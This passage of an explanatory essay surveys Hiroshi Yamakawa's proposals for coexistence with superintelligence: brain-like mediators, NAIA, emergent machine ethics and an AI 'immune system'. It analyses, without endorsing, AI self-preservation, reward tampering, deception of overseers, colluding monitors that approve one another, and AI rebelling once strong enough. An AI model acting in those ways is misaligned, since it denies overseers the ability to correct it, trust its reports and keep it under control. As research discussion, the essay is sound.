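- and as an advocate, it would make the case to other superintelligences for humanity's survival and welfare.

Some of these roles conflict. A successor has its own future to protect, so its interests in a dispute over energy or land could differ from those of the humans it speaks for. Humans need a messenger because they cannot follow the original conversation, so they would also find it hard to tell if the messenger was biased.

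Speed is another problem, because a mediator running a thousand times faster than a human would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. It would spend most of that time dealing with other AIs, and its loyalties could shift. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Yusuke Hayashi, one of ALIGN's directors, described simulations at the same July 2025 event in which language models with conflicting opinions talked to each other and their opinions tended to cancel out. These results are only suggestive for a brain-like AGI, which might hold its views more firmly.

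Thinking faster also doesn't mean thinking better. Someone with a century to study a difficult proof may still not understand it. Engineers could improve the mediator until it could follow a superintelligence, but each improvement might take it further from the human design that made it understandable. If the gap between humans and the superintelligence is large, there may be no design close enough to both.

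Yamakawa's best reply is that a brain-like mediator would be interpretable, so humans could inspect it and notice if it changed sides. The argument for a mediator therefore depends on the labels being accurate. Hayashi also presented a theory that agents with completely different internal structures can form shared concepts through communication. If he is right, humans and a superintelligence that is nothing like a brain might reach some understanding without a mediator.

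### Keeping its value after other AI moves ahead

Yamakawa no longer assumes that a brain-like AGI will come first. The Niigata paper calls for engineers to prepare to convert the earliest AGI into a brain-like one, whichever project builds it, and includes a promise to publish the design information as early as possible. It does not explain how the conversion would work. A large language model has no separate parts corresponding to the hippocampus or the amygdala, so engineers would probably have to build a new system, perhaps with the first AGI's help. The company that owned the first AGI would also need a reason to agree.

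Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji published "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence: Experiential Understanding and Partial Knowability" in the March 2026 issue of JSAI's journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Human brain-morphic AGI is Yamakawa's later name for AGI whose internal structure follows the human brain.

Both terms in the subtitle fit ideas in the Niigata paper. Experiential understanding most naturally means grasping a human state by going through something like it, rather than predicting it from descriptions. A language model can describe grief accurately because it has learned from many accounts of it, whereas a brain-morphic AGI would be meant to have processes that work as grief does in a person. Partial knowability suggests that people could understand some of what happens inside such an AI, even if they couldn't understand all of it.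 On this reading, a brain-morphic AGI would still be valuable if other AIs were more capable, because those AIs could lack both properties.

Each has a difficulty. If a brain-morphic AGI has no experiences, its understanding of grief may be no more based on experience than a language model's. If it does have experiences, its builders will have made something that can suffer so that it can explain suffering to others. Partial knowledge helps only with what it covers. Knowing that an AI is afraid would help its overseers, but they could still miss a plan to deceive them.

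The two properties still give Yamakawa a reason to build brain-morphic AGI even if another approach reaches AGI first. He gave this reason before he fell behind, arguing in 2017 that a human-like AI would be easier to live with.

### Language models and the 2030 target

Yamakawa's main writings on brain-like AGI say little about large language models. In a 2021 survey of the field, he credited OpenAI with "remarkable language model results". In 2025 he and his colleagues acknowledged the "remarkable performance" of recent AI but said that modelling the human brain was still a crucial challenge. He originally presented brain modelling as a faster way to reach AGI, but here he and his colleagues presented it as a goal in its own right.

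His expected date for AGI moved back and then became less specific. In the 2011–12 survey he guessed 2023. In 2017 he gave WBAI's target of around 2030 and was inclined to agree with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029. The Niigata paper says only "the near future". In July 2025 he called for concrete action over the next five years, a period that also ends around 2030.

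Kurzweil allowed 16 years between an AI equal to one person and an AI equal to all of humanity. Yamakawa thought it might take days or months, barring bottlenecks such as electricity, because an AGI could immediately supply many AI researchers that work around the clock. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, and progress has sped up over years, not days. This does not refute Yamakawa's forecast, which covers only the period after AGI arrives.

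By late 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Whether they count as AGI is debatable, because they still fall short of professionals on much paid work. But they are far closer to it than any system built from a brain reference architecture, and their developers did not design them from brain anatomy. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that transformers, the networks behind large language models, do not closely match any known brain network.

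Progress since 2017 is strong evidence against the claim that copying the brain is the quicker route to AGI. That year Yamakawa compared his framework to the early Benz motor car, because it was a whole design that engineers could improve part by part. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a third of the work was done, and expected researchers to finish the rest one problem at a time. By 2025 he and his colleagues conceded that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". He had also cited image-recognition networks as progress on one part of the brain, but some later networks recognised images more accurately while resembling the human visual system less.

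A modest version of the speed claim is still plausible. *Generative AI vs. AGI* suggests that developers could put language models inside a broader brain-based architecture, and that some of the brain's subnetworks may work somewhat like transformers. If today's models lack something essential, brain anatomy might help engineers find it. But Yamakawa would need to show that anatomy led engineers to the missing piece sooner than trial and error would have.

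Language models could also speed up his project. When the University of Tokyo announced his method in 2021, it listed three obstacles: the shortage of people who knew both neuroscience and software, the size of the literature, and the choice of how finely to describe the brain. AI that can read papers and write code eases the first two. Another kind of AGI might then arrive first and help produce a brain-like one, which is close to the order of events that the Niigata paper prepares for.

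## His case for coexistence with superintelligence

### Machines that keep the peace

In 2019 Yamakawa published a paper on how AI might protect humanity from itself. He started from a danger he had already raised in 2017, the growing number of people able to destroy humanity, and argued that humans have never managed to keep the peace on their own. An advanced AI system might do it for them by arbitrating their disputes, under three conditions:

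- the system runs continuously and stably;
- it has a way of intervening that keeps the peace on the basis of common values;
- and humanity can agree on at least a minimum of such values, for which he suggested the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The paper investigates only the first condition, through a thought experiment. Humans send a group of AI agents to an unknown planet to make it habitable. The agents share that goal, but they are spread out and have to react quickly, so each works out sub-goals for its own surroundings, and these sub-goals diverge. The agents can stay at peace if each is confident that all the others are pursuing acceptable goals, but Yamakawa saw three obstacles. Messages can fail or arrive late. Agents with different bodies and experience may understand the same goal differently. Checking every agent's goals against everyone else's takes a great deal of computation.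 Agents therefore team up with others like themselves, whose goals are easier to guess, and the teams start competing for resources.

His remedy is a distributed goal management system. When two agents clash, a third judges which sub-goal does more for the common goal, and both must follow its decision. Agents also monitor one another, and in an emergency they can suspend an agent whose goals look dangerous.

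Yamakawa assumes that the agents act in good faith and never pretend, lie or betray. His proposal depends almost entirely on this assumption. Without it, an agent that needed more energy could exaggerate the importance of its task, a monitor could overlook an ally's violations, and the loser of a dispute could ignore the ruling. Yamakawa also predicts that the agents will come to protect their own hardware, which would give them a motive to do these things. Good faith is a reasonable assumption for a fleet that one team designs and launches, but much less so for the AIs that would have to keep the peace on Earth, which rival companies and governments would build.

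### Preparing for AI that nobody controls

The agents protect their hardware because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

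In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), Yamakawa predicted that even an AI whose original goals served human welfare would probably become more concerned with its own survival over time. This goes beyond instrumental convergence, in which an AI protects itself as a means to its goal. A robot told to fetch coffee would protect itself so that it could fetch the coffee, and an AI that wanted people to flourish would protect itself for their sake. Yamakawa's prediction also requires survival to gradually replace the original goal. His most concrete evidence comes from an earlier paper with Matsuo, *Life revolution scenario* (2023), which described an AI that earns rewards by reading numbers off a display and sticks a piece of paper with a better number over it. The example shows that an AI can corrupt its own reward, but not that it will come to value survival for its own sake.

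In *Three-Path Consilience for Dureon* (February 2026), he argues more generally that instrumental convergence comes from whatever makes a thing persist in a changing environment, so it isn't limited to rational agents. Yamakawa lists five conditions for persistence, including adaptivity and self-production. If he is right, the AIs still running in the distant future will be good at surviving, but they may or may not care about people.

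Post-singularity symbiosis, which he proposed in 2024, is a research field for the case in which control fails. Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, presented it to JSAI's AGI group, and Yamakawa described it on LessWrong in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*. It has three premises:

- a superintelligence beyond human control is likely to arrive, because the technology is advancing and development is hard to stop;
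- a superintelligence that lasts will be motivated to preserve its software and the hardware that runs it;
- and humans should look for ways to survive that keep as many of their present values as these conditions allow.

Yamakawa describes research on coexistence with superintelligence as insurance. He accepts that nobody may need the results, because superintelligence might take more than a century to arrive, humanity might halt its development, or someone might find a way to control it. This is a good answer to critics who might say he has given up on control too early, as long as research on coexistence doesn't draw people and money away from research on control.

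He divides the field into three areas. The first, superintelligence analysis, covers how a superintelligence's values might develop, what could destabilise a society of such AIs, and when they would stop needing humans. The second, superintelligence guidance, covers ways to influence them, such as encouraging altruism or using a brain-like AI as a mediator. The third, human enhancement, covers how people would adapt, including by finding purpose without work, building decentralised institutions and settling in space.

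One of the guidance proposals fits badly with the rest. Yamakawa suggests that humans could make a superintelligence more robust by developing ways to attack it, such as electromagnetic pulses, or by pretending to have various kill switches. He warns that this could destroy trust. The bluff also seems unlikely to work, because a superintelligence could read the essay that proposes it.

### Digital life and the value of human help

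Yamakawa and Matsuo had gone further in 2023, proposing that humans voluntarily hand over their position as the technological rulers of the Earth to a society of digital life forms. They took the universal goal of life to be the "survival of information", and said humanity would have achieved it if information about humans and life on Earth lasted into the future, a standard humans could meet even if they died out. They did want a soft landing for people. Yamakawa's 2024 version drops the handover and stresses how a digital society could support a human one.

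He expects digital life to be more peaceful than biological life because it would reproduce and die differently. Organisms multiply by making near-copies of themselves, which compete for the same resources, and they fight to stay alive because they cannot restart after dying. A digital society could save an agent, leave it dormant and restart it when there was work for it. It could also design new members for particular jobs, and its members could communicate more reliably than animals do.

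But software is also much easier to copy than an animal. Yamakawa observes that among living things, greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones. The same could happen among AIs if some copied themselves onto every computer they could reach. He relies on the 2019 goal management system to prevent this, so his peaceful digital society still depends on agents being honest.

Digital life would also need factories, power and spare parts, which humans now provide. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Yamakawa estimated that AI would need more than a century to sustain itself without human help at the current level of technology. He got this figure by asking language models to rate 21 necessary technologies, such as self-repair and chip manufacturing, on a five-level scale of difficulty, where level 5 meant that a problem might take over a century.

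He ran the exercise five times, with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. In four runs, the models rated every technology as easier with more human help. Their estimates were several decades with full support and, for many technologies, just under a century with remote support. The second Gemini run reversed the pattern and rated the technologies as easiest for AIs alone in space, with most taking only a few decades. Yamakawa warned against trusting any of these predictions too much. They are the output of models that are now several generations old, and he noted that the exercise did not properly account for AI speeding up its own research.

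The length of this period matters because humans could trade their labour for good treatment only as long as AI needed it. But their labour would also help AI become independent, which would weaken their bargaining position. Humans could instead delay the technologies that would make AI independent, but Yamakawa thinks this might turn an AI against them if it wanted to survive.

### The NAIA vision and the hope of benevolence

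In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* (2025), Yamakawa considers how to get through the period before AI becomes independent. NAIA, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, would be an international body and the main point of contact between humanity and advanced AIs. A council would govern it, with selected AIs as special advisers. NAIA would adjust each AI's permissions according to continuous audits and publish estimates of the risk that AI will "betray" humanity. He hopes these estimates would also discourage wars, since leaders would know that a major conflict could give AI a reason to abandon them.

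The plan depends on the benevolent convergence hypothesis, the idea that under certain conditions some advanced AIs may come to hold benevolent values towards humans and other life. Yamakawa says the hypothesis is not proven. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), he says he adopts it because human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible.

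That gives a reason to hope the hypothesis is true but no evidence that it is. It also overstates how much depends on the hypothesis. If AI never became benevolent by itself, humans could still try to halt its development or find a way to control it, two possibilities Yamakawa had listed a year earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly challenges the hypothesis. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence would not become kind just by becoming smarter. Yamakawa (2024), in *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, acknowledges the thesis and explores whether a superintelligence might still value all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to it. The two ideas are compatible if something other than intelligence, such as the AI's surroundings or its original design, produces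 the benevolence. Yamakawa says researchers still have to identify those conditions.

Until then he wants moderate control, because rogue AIs would multiply if there were too little, and an AI under too much might calculate that it could pursue its goals better by breaking free. He would keep a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on large-scale harm, and let the AI's other ethical views develop more freely. A supporter of stricter control could reply that an AI that rebels against tight limits already has goals that conflict with human ones, and that looser limits give it more room to act on them. Yamakawa's position is stronger for AIs whose goals are mostly compatible with ours, because harsh limits could create a conflict where none existed.

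### The manifesto and its cultural claim

Yamakawa summarized his argument in one sentence for the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, which he announced at a technology fair near Tokyo on 13 June 2025. Its signatories declare that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), calls for "equal coexistence with AI" and contrasts this with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment.

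It presents the idea as growing out of Japan's tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. Speakers at the first dialogue event made similar points, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter. They saw Shinto's "eight million gods" as a model for a world of many AIs with different values, which they thought would be more stable than one dominant superintelligence.

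This tradition may make people in Japan more willing to treat AI well, but it doesn't show how AI will treat them. Yamakawa admitted in 2024 that his Japanese background could bias his proposals. But he does not assume that superintelligence will be friendly by default, an assumption that worried the organisers of Japan's first alignment conference. The manifesto also appeals to people outside Japan. Its early signatories included the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher in the United States who argues that humans cannot control sufficiently advanced AI.

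A LessWrong reader objected that people could coexist as equals with a superintelligence only if they first solved alignment or control, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies spending more on both problems, and that coexistence need not be equal. This reader thought Yamakawa was looking for ways people could still flourish if control failed and the AI turned out to be only partly aligned.

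The reply defends the research well, but it doesn't preserve the equality called for in the announcement. The objection also counts against the weaker version. A superintelligence that protects people when it has no need to must care about them to some extent, and giving AI that concern is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do. Yamakawa therefore needs much of the same outcome and differs from them mainly in how he hopes to reach it.

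### Letting ethics emerge

His proposed route is emergent machine ethics. In December 2025 he and three co-authors set out a framework for it, beginning with three objections to keeping AI under human control:

- human supervision cannot keep up with AI as its abilities grow;
- values that developers fix in advance cannot adapt as human values change;
- and developers cannot reliably control behaviour that arises when many AIs interact.

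Control researchers can answer the first objection by using AI to help with supervision. The second is the weakest, because developers can update an AI's values if the AI lets them. The third is harder to answer, because a group of AIs can cause harm that no member would cause alone.

The framework has three pillars. Ethics emergence dynamics is the study of how norms form among AIs and humans, using game theory and simulations of many learning agents. The inter-intelligence evaluation system is a platform on which AIs and humans would judge each other's conduct. Human co-creation groundwork is the effort to give AI good initial values, through methods such as having it learn from human behaviour. Alignment researchers already use these methods, but Yamakawa and his co-authors think they will fail as a means of permanent control and want to use them only to set those initial values. That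 goal is less demanding, but it would still not be met if an AI only appeared to have learned the values.

At a JSAI panel in August 2025, a speaker named Iwahashi objected to the whole approach, saying that people should carefully design AI's motivations because letting AI create its own is very risky. Yamakawa replied that some motivations might arise anyway through instrumental convergence. If so, designers have to plan for them, but this does not show that the ethics that emerge alongside them will be good.

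The researchers hope to find conditions that make a cooperative ethic evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone follows it, a few agents with a different strategy cannot take over. They give no worked example, so the one below is a standard game added for illustration.

Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round there is a probability w of another. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players expect 3/(1 − w) points each, while a constant defector facing tit-for-tat gets 5 once and then 1 per round. Defecting gains nothing if

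3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

When w is above 1/2, the defector does strictly worse. For example, at w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player expects 30 points against another tit-for-tat player, while a defector among them expects 14.

A society of defectors can also be stable. At w = 0.9, defectors expect 10 points from playing each other, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them expects only 9. Whether a society of AIs ends up cooperating can therefore depend on how it starts, so the values that humans supply at the beginning matter a great deal to the plan.

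The Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng's idea of "super co-alignment" is close to Yamakawa's. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) also rejects one-sided alignment and proposes that humans and superintelligence shape their values together. But it keeps external oversight, with interpretable methods for finding and correcting deception. Yamakawa would use oversight during the transition, but he puts more effort into preparing for when it no longer works.

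### When one side no longer needs the other

Tit-for-tat works because defectors lose the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose an AI becomes so independent that it still gets 3 points a round after humans stop cooperating with it. If w is the chance of another round, the AI expects 5 + 3w/(1 − w) points from defecting, which is 2 more than it would get by cooperating, whatever the value of w. AIs that still needed one another could keep cooperating among themselves and leave humans out.

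Yamakawa has known about this problem since at least 2023. He and Matsuo predicted that the relationship between humans and AI would stop being mutually beneficial in two steps, first when machines could fully reproduce human intelligence and then when robots surpassed the human body. After that, only humans would benefit, and nothing would guarantee that the AIs' original friendly values would last. The NAIA essay still lists the motivation of an independent AI as an open problem.

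When someone at the first dialogue asked what humans could still offer, he answered that biological societies have developed a robustness and redundancy that AI could learn from. At the August 2025 panel he said a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the value of diversity, because nobody can predict what the future will require, though he was unsure how far the AI would go to preserve it. These are reasons for an AI to study humans or keep some of them, but they would not protect most people, because an AI could learn from records or maintain a small population as a zoo does.

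The remaining possibility is that AI will care about people regardless of their usefulness. Yamakawa and his co-authors think that the way people treat today's AI may affect how a superintelligence regards humanity. Treating AI decently takes little effort and may help, but the superintelligence might not inherit its predecessors' attitudes.

### Can AIs keep each other in check?

Yamakawa also hopes that friendly AIs would restrain hostile ones. According to his chapter's page on the *AI Immune System (AIS)*, the immune system tracks what each AI did, and emergent machine ethics is used to evaluate whether the behaviour was acceptable. In February 2026 he accepted Yampolskiy's argument that humans cannot reliably monitor advanced AI, but estimated that about a third of Yampolskiy's reasons depend on the limits of human thinking and would not apply if AI did the monitoring. The others, including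 the danger that an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel, would still apply, but he argued that an imperfect immune system is much better than none.

The evaluation platform that Yamakawa and his co-authors describe relies on distributed mutual evaluation instead of central surveillance. Even an imperfect system of this kind needs mostly honest monitors, because AIs could use it to protect their allies or mark down their rivals. The 2019 design has the same weakness once its agents stop acting in good faith.

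The researchers plan to combine judgements from many different evaluators and to check how reliable the evaluations are. That could work against a few dishonest AIs, but it would help much less if most of the AIs had the same reason to turn against humans, because they could approve one another's conduct. In December 2025, Yamakawa and his co-authors still listed a prototype of the evaluation system as future work.
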